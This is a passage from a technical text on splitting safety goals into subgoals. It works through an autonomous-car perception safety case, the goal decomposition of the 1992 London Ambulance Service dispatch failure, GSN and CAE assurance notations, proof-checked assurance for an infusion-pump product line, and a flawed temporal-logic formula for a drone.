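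If the cases overlap, this kind of sum can give a probability above 1. For example, shares of 0.7 and 0.5 with a success rate of 0.99 in each case give 1.188. Adding up failures instead gives 0.012, which is a valid upper bound on the probability of failure but too high, because it counts the overlap twice. The analyst can get an exact figure by replacing two overlapping cases with three disjoint ones: only the first holds, only the second holds, or both hold. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde suggest the same treatment for causes of failure that depend on one another. This becomes laborious with many cases, since ten overlapping cases can combine in 1,023 ways.

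A constructed example shows how much a rare case can matter:

| Case | Share of situations | Failure rate within the case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000009 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| All | 1 | | 0.000118 |

The rare case accounts for about 85 per cent of all failures. Eliminating every failure in the common case would lower the total by less than 8 per cent, whereas halving the failure rate in the rare case would lower it by 42 per cent.

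Random testing is a slow way to learn about a rare case. Engineers need about 300 trials of the case without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the case arises in 1 in 100 situations, they need about 30,000 random trials to meet it 300 times, but only about 300 trials if they can create it on purpose.

The total also depends on the shares, which may change when people use the system somewhere new. If the rare case's share rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and the common case's share falls by the same amount, the total rises to about 0.000218.

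The table assumes that the system always recognises the case. Suppose it mistakes the rare case for the common one 5 per cent of the time, and always fails when it does. This adds about 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, which is more than four times the original total, so recognising the rare case would matter more than handling it well.

### Dividing up a car's perception errors

Developers of self-driving cars use the same arithmetic to connect claims about the whole car, such as how often it crashes, with claims about its perception software, such as how often a detector correctly identifies objects in images. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases often contain both kinds of claim without showing how one affects the other. They cite a published template whose sample claims are that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector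 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template does not show what the second figure implies for the first.

Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills this gap. Its top claim sets an upper bound on the probability that misperception causes a crash at a randomly chosen moment of driving. A moment lasts one frame, which is a single camera image or laser scan together with the software's interpretation of it.

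The first step divides this bound among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving scenario in which the car could do something dangerous and the sequences of errors that would make it do so. In one scenario, the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the dangerous sequences are those that lead it to turn when another vehicle is too close. Salay and colleagues split off any overlap between patterns as a separate pattern, so that the bounds can be added together. Developers can then treat the total as a risk budget and decide how much of it each pattern may use.

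The second step writes the bound for each pattern as a product:

crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

Exposure is the probability that a given moment is the end of such a scenario. The misperception rate is the probability that the scenario contains one of the dangerous sequences, and the crash rate is the probability of a crash when it does.

The third step divides the misperception rate over conditions that affect perception but not the car's movements, such as darkness, rain or a crowded street. As in the constructed example, each condition contributes its share multiplied by the rate within it. A formula then links the rate for whole sequences to the rate for single frames, which developers can measure by testing. The measurement counts only dangerous errors. Missing a distant parked car, for instance, lowers a detector's score on an ordinary benchmark but may not count here.

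No agent has to recognise these conditions while the car is driving. The detector works in the same way on crowded and empty streets, and only the people who sort the test data need to tell them apart. The new monitorability demand that arose in the hospital therefore doesn't arise here, but coverage still matters at every step:

| What the argument divides | How it covers what is left over |
|---|---|
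| Crashes, by pattern | A separate bound for crashes outside every pattern |
| Errors within a scenario, by sequence | A claim that no crash occurs in the scenario without one of the listed sequences |
| Scenarios, by perception condition | A "nominal" condition, defined as none of the others |

The first row is the hardest to support with evidence. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios, published by the US road safety agency, that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent could be the basis for the separate bound. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated ones. The assumption is doubtful for perception, because software can miss things that people hardly ever miss.

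The nominal condition in the last row covers everything by definition, but it may include a difficult condition that nobody has identified. The argument also assumes that everything in the car except the perception component works as designed. Developers can relax this assumption, for example by adding a failure rate for the camera.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern in detail, in which the car has to brake for a stopped car. They tested PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, on recordings of daytime driving in clear summer weather in and around Karlsruhe. Their car had a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour and processed ten frames a second.

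They first calculated how many errors it takes to cause a crash. In the worst case, the car stops braking and accelerates when it is 19.65 metres from the obstacle, a stopped car. It will then crash if braking is interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. Another part of the software remembers detected objects and forgets one only after the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of an approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

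Next they divided the approaches into ordinary scenes and crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses in crowded scenes. They used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval for each measured quantity:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured rate of misses per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on that rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
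| Upper bound on the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to 0.0000998. Salay and colleagues cautiously assumed that every such sequence ends in a crash, so they set the crash rate to 1. For exposure, they assumed a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart on average. At top speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, which gives an exposure of about 0.0022. Multiplying the three figures gives a bound for the pattern of about 0.00000022 per frame.

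The bound allows about one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres. No regulator would accept a car that crashed that often, but the figure is a deliberately cautious upper limit on the true rate. The researchers studied only one pattern, so the bound for crashes outside it is still missing.

Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the misperception bound, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because only 67 of the test frames were crowded, which makes the confidence interval wide. If the measured rates replaced the upper bounds, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1 per cent. If the researchers had tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and found the same rate of misses, the total bound would have been almost nine times lower. The developers' most useful next step would therefore be to collect more crowded frames rather than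 improve the detector.

The researchers calculated that interval with a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames, but a rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means only three misses. An exact calculation puts the upper end of the interval at about 0.154 instead of 0.110. Because a crash takes at least 14 misses, this small change raises the total bound about sixteenfold.

The calculation also assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If it misses one stopped car in a thousand this way, the misperception rate is at least 0.001, ten times the calculated bound. The average rate of misses per frame would hardly change, so the problem would not show up in the test results in the table.

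SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, published a version of the paper in 2022. The researchers planned extensions, including a more systematic treatment of confidence and a way to separate unidentified difficult conditions from truly nominal ones. They also proposed different formulas for typical and unusual cars, which is another split by case. Developers would need to know how common unusual cars are and have enough examples of them to test.

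## A worked decomposition: dispatching ambulances in London

In the early 1990s the London Ambulance Service received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. On 26 October 1992 it began to rely on software that chose which ambulance to send, and its staff stopped using paper records. By the next afternoon the staff were choosing ambulances themselves again, and on 4 November the computers stopped working. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes both failures. Letier and van Lamsweerde later used the service as their main example of how to split a goal. They start from a goal that no single agent can ensure and end with a requirement that the dispatching software can meet.

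### The goal and its three gaps

National standards gave an ambulance service three minutes from the call to mobilise an ambulance, which means getting a crew on its way, and 14 minutes to reach the scene. That leaves 11 minutes for the drive. The goal is therefore that for every urgent call reporting an incident, the service mobilises, in under three minutes, an available ambulance that can reach the scene within 11. In slightly simplified form:

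UrgentCall(inc) ⇒ ◊≤3min ∃ amb: Mobilised(amb, inc) ∧ ● (Available(amb) ∧ DrivingTime(amb, inc) ≤ 11)

Here ∃ amb means "there is an ambulance such that", and ● means "in the previous state". The formula refers to the previous state because an ambulance stops being available when its crew sets off.

The dispatching software cannot be responsible for this goal, for three reasons:

- It lacks monitorability, because it cannot observe where the incident is, where the ambulances are or which of them are available.
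- It lacks controllability, because ambulance crews, not the software, decide when an ambulance moves and where it goes.
- The goal is externally unachievable when no available ambulance is within 11 minutes of the scene.

Letier and van Lamsweerde deal with these gaps in four steps.

### Step 1: a form for each incident

The software cannot observe the incident, but it can keep a record of it. Letier and van Lamsweerde call this tactic "introduce tracking object". It is a special case of introducing an accuracy goal, in which the stand-in is a record with its own copy of each attribute that matters. The patient record in their hospital example was also a tracking object. The tactic produces three subgoals: every object has exactly one record, the record matches the object, and the original goal holds with the record in place of the object.

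The record here is an incident form, which a control assistant fills in while talking to the caller.

| Subgoal | Who takes it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Within time *f* of an urgent call, a form exists for it | Control assistant | None |
| The form gives the incident's true location and the time of the call | Control assistant | None, according to Letier and van Lamsweerde |
| Within three minutes of the call time on the form, the service mobilises an available ambulance that is within 11 minutes of the location on the form | Nobody yet | The software cannot observe or move ambulances, and there may be none nearby |

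The form must record the time of the call because the third subgoal applies only once the form is complete, and part of the three minutes has passed by then.

The second row is doubtful. A control assistant hears a caller describe a place but does not see the incident, so by the strict test the assistant cannot monitor the incident's location. The inquiry noted that callers often give incomplete or inaccurate details. A more careful split would add the domain assumption that the caller's description is correct.

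Another tactic in the catalogue is to add monitorability by giving the agent access to a variable it could not monitor, for example through a new sensor. The London software did this to a limited extent with its gazetteer, a computerised index of places that could identify public telephone boxes. A caller in a telephone box no longer had to know the address, although the box might still be some way from the accident.

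### Step 2: an order to the crew

The software cannot move an ambulance, but it can issue an order to a crew. Letier and van Lamsweerde use this allocation order as a milestone, splitting the last subgoal in two:

| Subgoal | Who takes it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Within time *g* of the form's completion, an order sends an available ambulance that is within 11 minutes | Nobody yet | The software cannot observe ambulances, and there may be none nearby |
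| Within time *h* of the order, that ambulance is on its way | Ambulance crew | None at this level of detail |

The more direct remedy in the catalogue is to add controllability, for example by fitting a motor so that software can open a gate. No device available in 1992 could drive an ambulance to a patient, so the crew had to remain in the chain.

The two subgoals don't quite imply the goal they replace, and Letier and van Lamsweerde say that they left out further subgoals and domain properties for brevity. Two are easy to identify. The ambulance must still be available and within 11 minutes when the crew sets off, which may be as late as *h* after the order. It must not receive an order for a second incident in the meantime.

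The London system prevented double orders by making an ambulance unavailable to others as soon as an allocator (a member of staff who assigns ambulances) selected it. This created a new way to fail, because if the allocator didn't then mobilise the ambulance, nobody else could send it. On 26 October one allocator reportedly selected ambulances without mobilising them.

The crew's subgoal also contains its own chain, because the crew has to receive the order. In their 2000 paper, van Lamsweerde and Letier give the links for an ambulance with a mobile data terminal, a small screen with buttons. The software sends the order, the radio network transmits it, the terminal displays it and the crew acts on it. A crew at its station could get the order from a printer instead.

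### Step 3: an ambulance within reach

No software can allocate a nearby ambulance if there isn't one. The catalogue offers two tactics for such cases. The analyst can weaken the goal so that it makes an exception for the impossible situation, or add a goal that prevents the situation. Letier and van Lamsweerde recommend prevention when the goal concerns safety and the situation is intolerable, as it is here. The allocation subgoal becomes

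□ AmbulanceNear

FormComplete ⇒ ◊≤g (AmbulanceAllocated ∨ ¬AmbulanceNear)

The first line means that every location always has an available ambulance within 11 minutes. The second, the companion goal, is the old subgoal with an exception. Together they imply the old subgoal, because the first ensures that the exception never applies.

| Subgoal | Who takes it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every location always has an available ambulance within 11 minutes | Left open | A shortage of ambulances can make it impossible |
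| Within *g* of the form's completion, an order sends such an ambulance, unless there is none | Nobody yet | The software cannot observe ambulances |

The first subgoal covers every location in London because nobody knows in advance where the next incident will be. It would be hard to guarantee, since the service had 305 emergency ambulances for just over 600 square miles and received about one emergency call a minute. Managers can make shortages rarer by changing rosters and moving ambulances, but a large enough accident would still cause one. The step is useful because it moves the impossibility from the software's goal to a goal about resources, where somebody can plan for it.

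The official targets allowed for some failures. In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) cite government standards from 1992 requiring ambulances to arrive within 14 minutes in 95 per cent of cases and within eight minutes in 50 per cent. Their example specification puts the service's existing performance at 80 and 35 per cent respectively.

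If a shortage does occur, the exception lets the software meet its subgoal by doing nothing when a form is complete and no ambulance is near, even if an ambulance becomes free a few seconds later. A patient whose ambulance would take 12 minutes still needs one, so the analyst should add a subgoal for this case. The London designers provided for it. A call taker could accept the software's proposal if the ambulance was within 11 minutes, and otherwise a human allocator had to choose.

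### Step 4: a record for each ambulance

The companion goal still depends on the true status and location of every ambulance. Letier and van Lamsweerde introduce a second tracking object, a record for each ambulance:

| Subgoal | Who takes it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every ambulance always has the same single record | Left open | Depends on who keeps the records |
| The record shows correctly whether the ambulance is available and where it is | Needs further splitting | No single agent can ensure it |
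| Within *g* of the form's completion, the software orders an ambulance that the records show as available and within 11 minutes, unless they show none | Dispatching software | None |

Only the last row is a requirement on the software, because everything it mentions is either a record the software can read or an order it can issue.

The exception now depends on the records instead of the ambulances. If the records wrongly show that no ambulance is near, the software meets its requirement even if a free crew is parked around the corner. If they wrongly show that an ambulance is free, the software sends an order to a crew that can't respond.

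For the accuracy subgoal, Letier and van Lamsweerde list five candidates: ambulance staff, radio operators, the terminals, the tracking system and the dispatching software. In one design, crews tell a radio operator where they are and the operator updates the record. The 1992 system used an automatic vehicle location system, another case of adding a sensor.

The system relied on buttons on the terminals to track each ambulance's status. The crew pressed one button when they set off, another when they reached the scene, and so on. This illustrates another tactic in the catalogue, replacing a state that the agent cannot monitor with events that it can. The software cannot observe that an ambulance is free, but it can receive the signal sent when the crew presses the "free" button. However, the record stays correct only if every signal arrives. A lost signal leaves the status wrong until the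 next one, whereas an error in location is soon corrected because the system repeats the reading every few seconds.

The catalogue also has tactics for gaps that this goal doesn't have. For instance, an analyst can add a deadline to a goal that an agent could otherwise postpone forever, or make a goal depend on the previous state instead of the current one.

### The three-minute budget

The encoding of the call, the allocation and the mobilisation happen one after another, so their time limits must satisfy

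f + g + h ≤ 3 minutes

Letier and van Lamsweerde do not specify the three values. As in the hospital chain, one agent can take longer only if another takes less time. If callers needed 120 seconds to explain where they are, the software and the crew would have only 60 seconds in total.

Automation mainly shortens the middle part. Under the manual system, a conveyor belt carried paper forms to a collection point, where someone assigned each one to an allocator. The allocator chose an ambulance and passed the form to a dispatcher, who telephoned the station or asked a radio operator to call the crew. The designers of the new system hoped to mobilise an ambulance in under a minute in simple cases.

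The budget leaves out the time before anyone answers the telephone, because the form records when the assistant took the call. On 26 October the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. The service could have met the goal for every call it answered that day and still left callers waiting far too long. An analyst could include the wait by starting the clock when the telephone first rings. This would add a fourth time limit, and the service would need enough control assistants to meet it.

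### The order of the steps and the choice of design

Letier and van Lamsweerde say it isn't clear in advance which gap to close first. In their work on this system and on the BART trains of the San Francisco Bay Area, they often changed the order. The final requirements stayed the same, but the intermediate goals and the layout of the graph changed. They kept the order they found easiest to explain.

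That claim comes from experience rather than proof, and it depends on accurate records. If the decomposition had introduced the ambulance records before dealing with shortages, the goal of always having an ambulance nearby would have been about the records rather than the ambulances themselves. The two versions of the goal are equivalent if the records are accurate, but inaccurate records could show an ambulance near every location when some locations had none.

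The choice between tactics matters much more. Software, a human allocator or both could choose the ambulance, and the order could go by radio or terminal. Letier and van Lamsweerde acknowledge that their method generates such alternatives but does not help evaluate them. Applying the tactics well also takes a good deal of creativity and domain knowledge.

In their 2004 paper, Letier and van Lamsweerde try to fill this gap by attaching measurable quantities to goals, such as the response time for each reported incident. They object to methods that score designs on a scale without units, because nobody can check whether a goal like "fast intervention" is satisfied to degree 0.7. But the service can measure the share of incidents that an ambulance reaches within 14 minutes, so it can later check whether a prediction was right. Later work on the same problem includes van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning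 About Alternative Requirements Options*, which presents a simpler quantitative technique, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis*, which presents a method for estimating how likely obstacles are.

### What failed in October 1992

The inquiry team concluded that the computer system did not fail in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October. It did what its designers intended, but the design needed almost perfect information about the location and status of every vehicle. The following table compares the subgoals with the team's findings.

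| Subgoal | Who took it | Findings for 26 and 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| A form exists soon after the call | Control assistants | There were too few assistants, and callers waited for an answer |
| The ambulance records are accurate | Crews, terminals, radio network, location system and software | The records became less and less accurate |
| The software orders a nearby ambulance in time | Software | It slowed down under load and sometimes made wrong choices of its own |
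| The crew of that ambulance sets off in time | Crews | Some crews took a different vehicle, or a different crew went |
| An ambulance is always near | Nobody in particular | Fewer ambulances appeared to be available |

The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry attributed some bad allocations to errors in the software's allocation routine. It believed that most happened because the system had the wrong location or status for a more suitable vehicle, a failure that falls under the second row.

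The records were wrong for many reasons. Some crews forgot to press the status buttons or pressed them in the wrong order, and others gave up after repeated transmission problems. Radio signals failed to get through in some parts of London, and the channels were overloaded when crews came on duty. During the months of trials, the software had also failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet because of a formula error that the suppliers corrected only in October.

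These errors then made one another worse. Because its records were wrong, the software sent several ambulances to one incident or passed over the closest ambulance. It also produced more error messages than the staff could clear, and the growing queue slowed it down. Patients waited longer, so people rang again to ask where the ambulance was, which made it harder for new callers to get through. Frustrated crews may have become less careful with the buttons, which would have made the records even less accurate. The sum *f* + *g* + *h* leaves out these effects because it treats the time limits as independent of the accuracy of the records.

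The inquiry found that the service carried fewer emergency patients on the two days than on an average October day, although managers had suggested that the days were unusually busy. Much of the increase in calls came from people ringing back and from duplicate reports that the system failed to recognise. The formal goal also handles duplicates badly. Read literally, it requires another ambulance when a second witness rings after the first ambulance has left, because it applies to every call. The 2004 formula for reaching the scene avoids this by counting incidents instead of calls.

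The changes on 26 October also provide a rough test of who should be responsible for accuracy. The software worked the same way before and after that date. Until then, allocators worked beside radio operators in one of three divisions of the city, with paper records as a backup, and could correct a wrong status or overrule a bad proposal. On 26 October the managers removed the paper, separated allocators from radio operators and ran all of London as one area. From the afternoon of 27 October, staff found suitable ambulances by contacting the nearest station, which worked reasonably well for a week. The service also added call takers, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that people had been making up for inaccurate records.

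### The crash in November

The failure of 4 November had a different cause. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system mobilised a vehicle. Shortly after two in the morning, the memory ran out and the system locked up. The backup server did not take over. The suppliers had set it up for a system without printers, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap.

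Staff could no longer print call details or send orders through the computer, so they went back to paper, voice and telephone. There was little disruption because it was a quiet time of night.

In this decomposition, the link between the order and the crew failed. The closest entry in van Lamsweerde and Letier's obstacle tables for this system is "mobilisation order not sent", for which they cite a lack of free telephone lines. Designers using their method can identify that an order may not go out and plan a fallback, but they would not have found the faulty code this way.

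Newspapers and a trade union linked the October breakdown to patients' deaths, with reports of as many as 20. The inquiry team said that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them.

### An analysis made afterwards

Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the goal graph from the inquiry report after the 1992 failure, derived obstacles from it and compared these with what had gone wrong. They found that their obstacles covered the problems that had occurred, along with many that had not. This is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the failure, because they already knew about the inaccurate records. A fairer test would give analysts only the documents from 1991 and see which obstacles they found.

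The split also keeps an unrealistic demand from the original design, since its accuracy subgoal requires every record to match its ambulance exactly at all times. Writing this demand down makes it easier to question, but somebody still has to decide what should happen when a record is wrong. The inquiry team thought the location system was about as reliable as one could be in a city like London, and wanted the software to cope with occasional errors.

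Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest several ways to do so. If a crew takes a different vehicle from the one in the order, it could tell the radio operator, who would correct the record. A terminal could signal an error when a crew presses an unexpected button. If a crew doesn't respond to an order, the system could alert someone to send another ambulance.

The project team had warnings from months of trials, which had revealed lost signals and wrong locations, and 81 problem reports were still unresolved on 26 October. The service had classed two of these as severe, and one concerned the software misreading status signals from the terminals. A goal graph could have shown how much depended on those signals. It might not have delayed the launch, because the managers were under heavy pressure to improve response times and had already missed a deadline in January. In February 1993 the Health Secretary,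 Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that the inquiry had found failures "on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

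## Writing and checking a split as an assurance argument

An assessor has usually not taken part in the design, so an assurance argument has to show why the subgoals are enough to meet the safety goal. In GSN, the safety goal is the parent goal, with a strategy node, the subgoals and any assumptions below it. The conditions that make the split valid are easy to leave out, so a careful author states them as separate claims. For a split by chain, the claims are that the links meet and their delays fit within the deadline. For a split by case, they are that the cases cover every situation and the system recognises which one applies.

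### Two arguments written out

The hospital chain, in which a nurse must reach a patient within 180 seconds, could look like this:

- Goal 1: A nurse reaches the patient within 180 seconds of the patient's pulse becoming unsafe.
  - Context: A pulse is unsafe if it is outside the range that the doctor set for that patient.
  - Strategy: Argue along the chain from the pulse to the record, the alarm and the nurse.
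    - Assumption: The patient stays in the same bed until the nurse arrives.
    - Goal 2: Within 5 seconds of the pulse becoming unsafe, the patient's record shows an unsafe pulse.
    - Goal 3: Within 5 seconds of the record showing an unsafe pulse, the software sends an alarm signal with the patient's bed number.
    - Goal 4: Within 168 seconds of an alarm sounding at the nurses' desk, a nurse reaches the bed whose number it shows.
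    - Goal 5 (the links meet): Within 2 seconds of the software sending an alarm signal, an alarm sounds at the nurses' desk and shows the same bed number.
    - Goal 6 (the delays fit): The delays in Goals 2 to 5 add up to at most 180 seconds.

Goals 2 to 4 leave a gap in the chain, because Goal 3 ends with an electronic signal and Goal 4 starts with a sound. If the buzzer is broken, all three can be true while nobody comes. Goal 5 closes this gap but takes two seconds, so the nurse has 168 seconds here instead of 170. Goal 6 adds up the times, 5 + 5 + 2 + 168 = 180, so an engineer who wants to change one delay can see that there is no time to spare.

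The next argument splits by case. It concerns a patient who has a bedside monitor and a portable one:

- Goal 1: Whenever the patient's pulse is unsafe, an alarm alerts a nurse.
  - Strategy: Argue over where the patient is.
    - Goal 2: If the patient is in bed with an unsafe pulse and the bed sensor reads "occupied", the bedside monitor alerts a nurse.
    - Goal 3: If the patient is walking about with an unsafe pulse and the bed sensor reads "empty", the portable monitor alerts a nurse.
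    - Goal 4 (coverage): The patient is always either in bed or walking about.
    - Goal 5 (recognition): The bed sensor reads "occupied" whenever the patient is in bed and "empty" whenever the patient is walking about.

Writing Goal 4 down makes it easier to find counterexamples. A patient in the bath is neither in bed nor walking about, and has probably taken the portable monitor off. Replacing "walking about" with "not in bed" would make Goal 4 true by definition, but Goal 3 would then cover patients in the bath, and the hospital would need a monitor that works there. Goal 5 fails if a visitor sits on the empty bed.

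The step needs Goal 5 because Goals 2 and 3 mention the sensor. If the author removed the sensor from both, Goals 2 to 4 would imply Goal 1 without Goal 5. The evidence for Goals 2 and 3 would then also have to show correct recognition. Both arrangements are sound, but in the second a reviewer has to look one level further down to find the sensor.

### What the notation leaves unchecked

*Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) separates three things that people mean when they call an argument formal. The argument may follow fixed rules about how its parts connect, it may use symbols instead of words, or its premises may guarantee its conclusion. GSN provides only the first. Its rules determine which shapes an author may join but place almost no limits on the text inside them. If the author deleted the coverage goal from the second argument, the diagram would still be correct GSN.

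Even the strategy node is optional, and so is a justification for the strategy. Rushby points out that in the GSN standard's own sample argument, the top goal connects to two subgoals with no strategy between them. He regards the omissions as abbreviations, which are harmless if everyone fills them in the same way, but readers may fill them in differently. If the hospital chain had no strategy node, a reader could take it for a list of independent safeguards and conclude that a slow nurse matters little as long as the alarm works.

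Context nodes cause a similar problem. The one in the first argument could be a definition of "unsafe" or a claim that the software uses the doctor's range. A claim would need evidence. Rushby reports that Graydon found three such readings of context nodes in use and argued that they should only explain terms. On that reading, the first argument contains no claim about which range the software uses, so the evidence for Goal 2 has to show this.

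An assumption is logically another subgoal, because a claim holds only if everything it rests on holds. The order of subclaims can matter, though, because some make sense only if others are true. Rushby suggests reading each subclaim assuming the earlier ones are true. If authors could also rely on later ones, two subclaims might each depend on the other.

### Side-claims in Claims-Arguments-Evidence

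The other widely used notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard. Its diagrams resemble GSN's, with claims in place of goals and argument nodes in place of strategies. But CAE requires an argument node between a claim and its subclaims, and that node contains more of the reasoning than a GSN strategy does.

CAE also has a standard place for the extra claims about a split. Its users build arguments from blocks, each representing one common kind of step. A decomposition block divides a claim into subclaims and includes a side-claim, which Rushby calls a "side-warrant", that must ensure the subclaims together imply the claim. Adelard distinguishes several kinds of decomposition block, including decomposition by component, by operating mode and by environment.

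A component block can be sound for one property and not for another. A program raises no runtime errors if none of its components does, but an aircraft can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. In another of Rushby's examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These add up to 9, so the side-claim must be that passing data between the subsystems takes at most 1 millisecond in total. Goals 5 and 6 in the hospital chain play the same role as this side-claim.

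The blocks closest to a split by case are those for modes and environments. A claim about an aircraft system might have subclaims for when the aircraft is on the ground, in the air and in transition between the two, with a side-claim that there are no other modes. The A320 at Warsaw spent nine seconds with one landing gear leg on the runway. A reviewer of such an argument would have had to ask whether "in transition" included that state and what the braking system should do in it.

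A GSN author can include the same claims as ordinary subgoals, as in the two hospital arguments. CAE's advantage is that an author who uses a decomposition block has to fill in the side-claim or visibly leave it empty. GSN also has reusable patterns, but many of them cover a whole argument instead of one step, which, according to Rushby, makes it harder to state exactly when they are valid.

### Checking the step by proof

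A side-claim that subclaims imply a claim is something a computer can check, provided that the claims are precise enough. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define a small language of GSN-like arguments for this purpose. It contains goals, evidence and strategies. A strategy that splits goal *g* into g₁, …, gₙ is sound if

g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ⟹ g

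This is the completeness condition for refinements, with any domain assumptions written as subgoals. If every strategy in an argument is sound and every piece of evidence is adequate for its goal, the top goal follows. The check doesn't use the text of the strategy node, which Murphy and colleagues treat as a label for human readers, so an argument can pass even if its strategy node describes the wrong reasoning.

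Their example of a chain concerns the order of events. "*a* precedes *b*" means that *b* does not occur unless *a* has occurred first:

precedes(a, b) = ¬b W a

To split this goal, the author chooses an intermediate event *c* and writes two subgoals, precedes(a, c) and precedes(c, b). If *b* occurs, the second subgoal implies that *c* occurred earlier, and the first implies that *a* occurred before *c*, so *a* occurred before *b*. The strategy is sound because "precedes" is transitive.

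For instance, *a* could be a doctor prescribing a drug, *c* a pharmacist checking the prescription and *b* a pump delivering a dose. Unlike the nurse's chain, this one doesn't require anything to happen, so a pump that never starts satisfies it. It also allows the pump to deliver any number of doses after one prescription and one check, which a hospital wouldn't want. The goal is therefore too weak, but the proof of transitivity is still correct because it concerns only whether the subgoals imply the goal.

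For splits by case, Murphy and colleagues use a template from earlier work by Viger and colleagues, called domain decomposition. The parent goal is that every member of a set S has a property P. The author chooses sets X₁, …, Xₙ and writes one subgoal for each, that all its members have P. The template is valid if

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The proof is the same as for other splits by case, with members of S in place of states. The sets may overlap and may contain things outside S.

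In the hospital, S would be all situations in which the patient's pulse is unsafe, and P would be that an alarm alerts a nurse. An unsafe pulse in the bath is in S but in neither of the two sets, so the condition fails. The template does not cover whether the case is recognized correctly. If the bed sensor misreads, the subgoal for that situation is false, and whoever supplies the evidence has to find that out.

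Murphy and colleagues assume that somebody can always decide whether the template's condition holds. That is reasonable for a list of states in a software model. But nobody can go through every situation that could arise in a hospital, so the author of a hospital argument would have to add a side-claim, with its own evidence, that the cases cover them all.

### What the proofs and the pump study cover

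The computer-checked proofs come from an earlier paper. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They were interested in product lines, which are families of similar products with different optional features. Writing a separate argument for each product takes too long, so they wanted one argument for the whole family. In Lean they proved, among other things, that:

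- the steps in the family's argument are sound exactly when the steps in the argument derived for each product are sound;
- a valid template for single products stays valid for the family if its condition holds for every product and the adaptation is correct;
- domain decomposition in particular can be adapted in this way;
- two automatic ways of dividing up a finite set, one member at a time or by the features that members depend on, always cover it.

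The 2025 paper gives the definitions and proofs in ordinary mathematical form and adds a method for updating an argument when the products change. Murphy and colleagues tried it on a software model of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. The model had five optional features with 20 valid combinations. The top goal was that the pump is not delivering a dose immediately after an alarm.

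A search of the model found all the alarm states, and the tool created one subgoal for each. For the excessive dose rate alarm, a model checker (a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model) found no violation in any version of the pump that has this alarm.

The researchers then let users program the infusion rate, which added an alarm for unsafe settings, and extended the display. They counted 25 valid combinations in the new design. The tool reported that the split was incomplete for the new combinations because no subgoal covered the new alarm. Among the old combinations, those with a display needed their model-checking result rechecked, while those without one kept all their assurance. A manual reviewer could easily have missed the new alarm, since every existing subgoal still looked correct.

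The study by Murphy and colleagues is small. They wrote a partial argument themselves to demonstrate the method, and they describe it as showing that the approach is feasible. Their tool relied on people to verify the templates in advance, so it didn't run a proof each time it used one.

The top goal's formula for the dose-rate alarm constrains only the state right after the alarm. A pump that paused for one step and then resumed while the alarm was still sounding would satisfy it. In the 2024 version of the study, which used a slightly different pump, Murphy and colleagues required the pump to deliver nothing until someone cleared the alarm. Both properties are legitimate to check, and an argument for either can be sound, but the older one would protect a patient better.

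### An earlier attempt with an unmanned aircraft

In 2012 Brunel and Cazin tried to verify a safety argument for an unmanned aircraft. According to Graydon, they translated the claims in a KAOS goal structure into temporal logic so that a program could check whether the subgoals implied their parent goal.

One claim was that the function for detecting and avoiding obstacles is correct. As Graydon quotes it, the formula amounts to

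□ (distance < minimum) → (distance ≠ 0 U distance > minimum)

The formula is presumably meant to require that whenever an obstacle is too close, the aircraft doesn't touch it before getting far enough away again. But a pair of brackets is missing. By the usual rules, □ applies only to the first bracket, so the formula begins "if the obstacle is always too close". In that case the distance never exceeds the minimum, so the right-hand side is false. The whole formula therefore requires only that the obstacle is far enough away at some moment. An aircraft that starts well clear and then hits the obstacle satisfies it.

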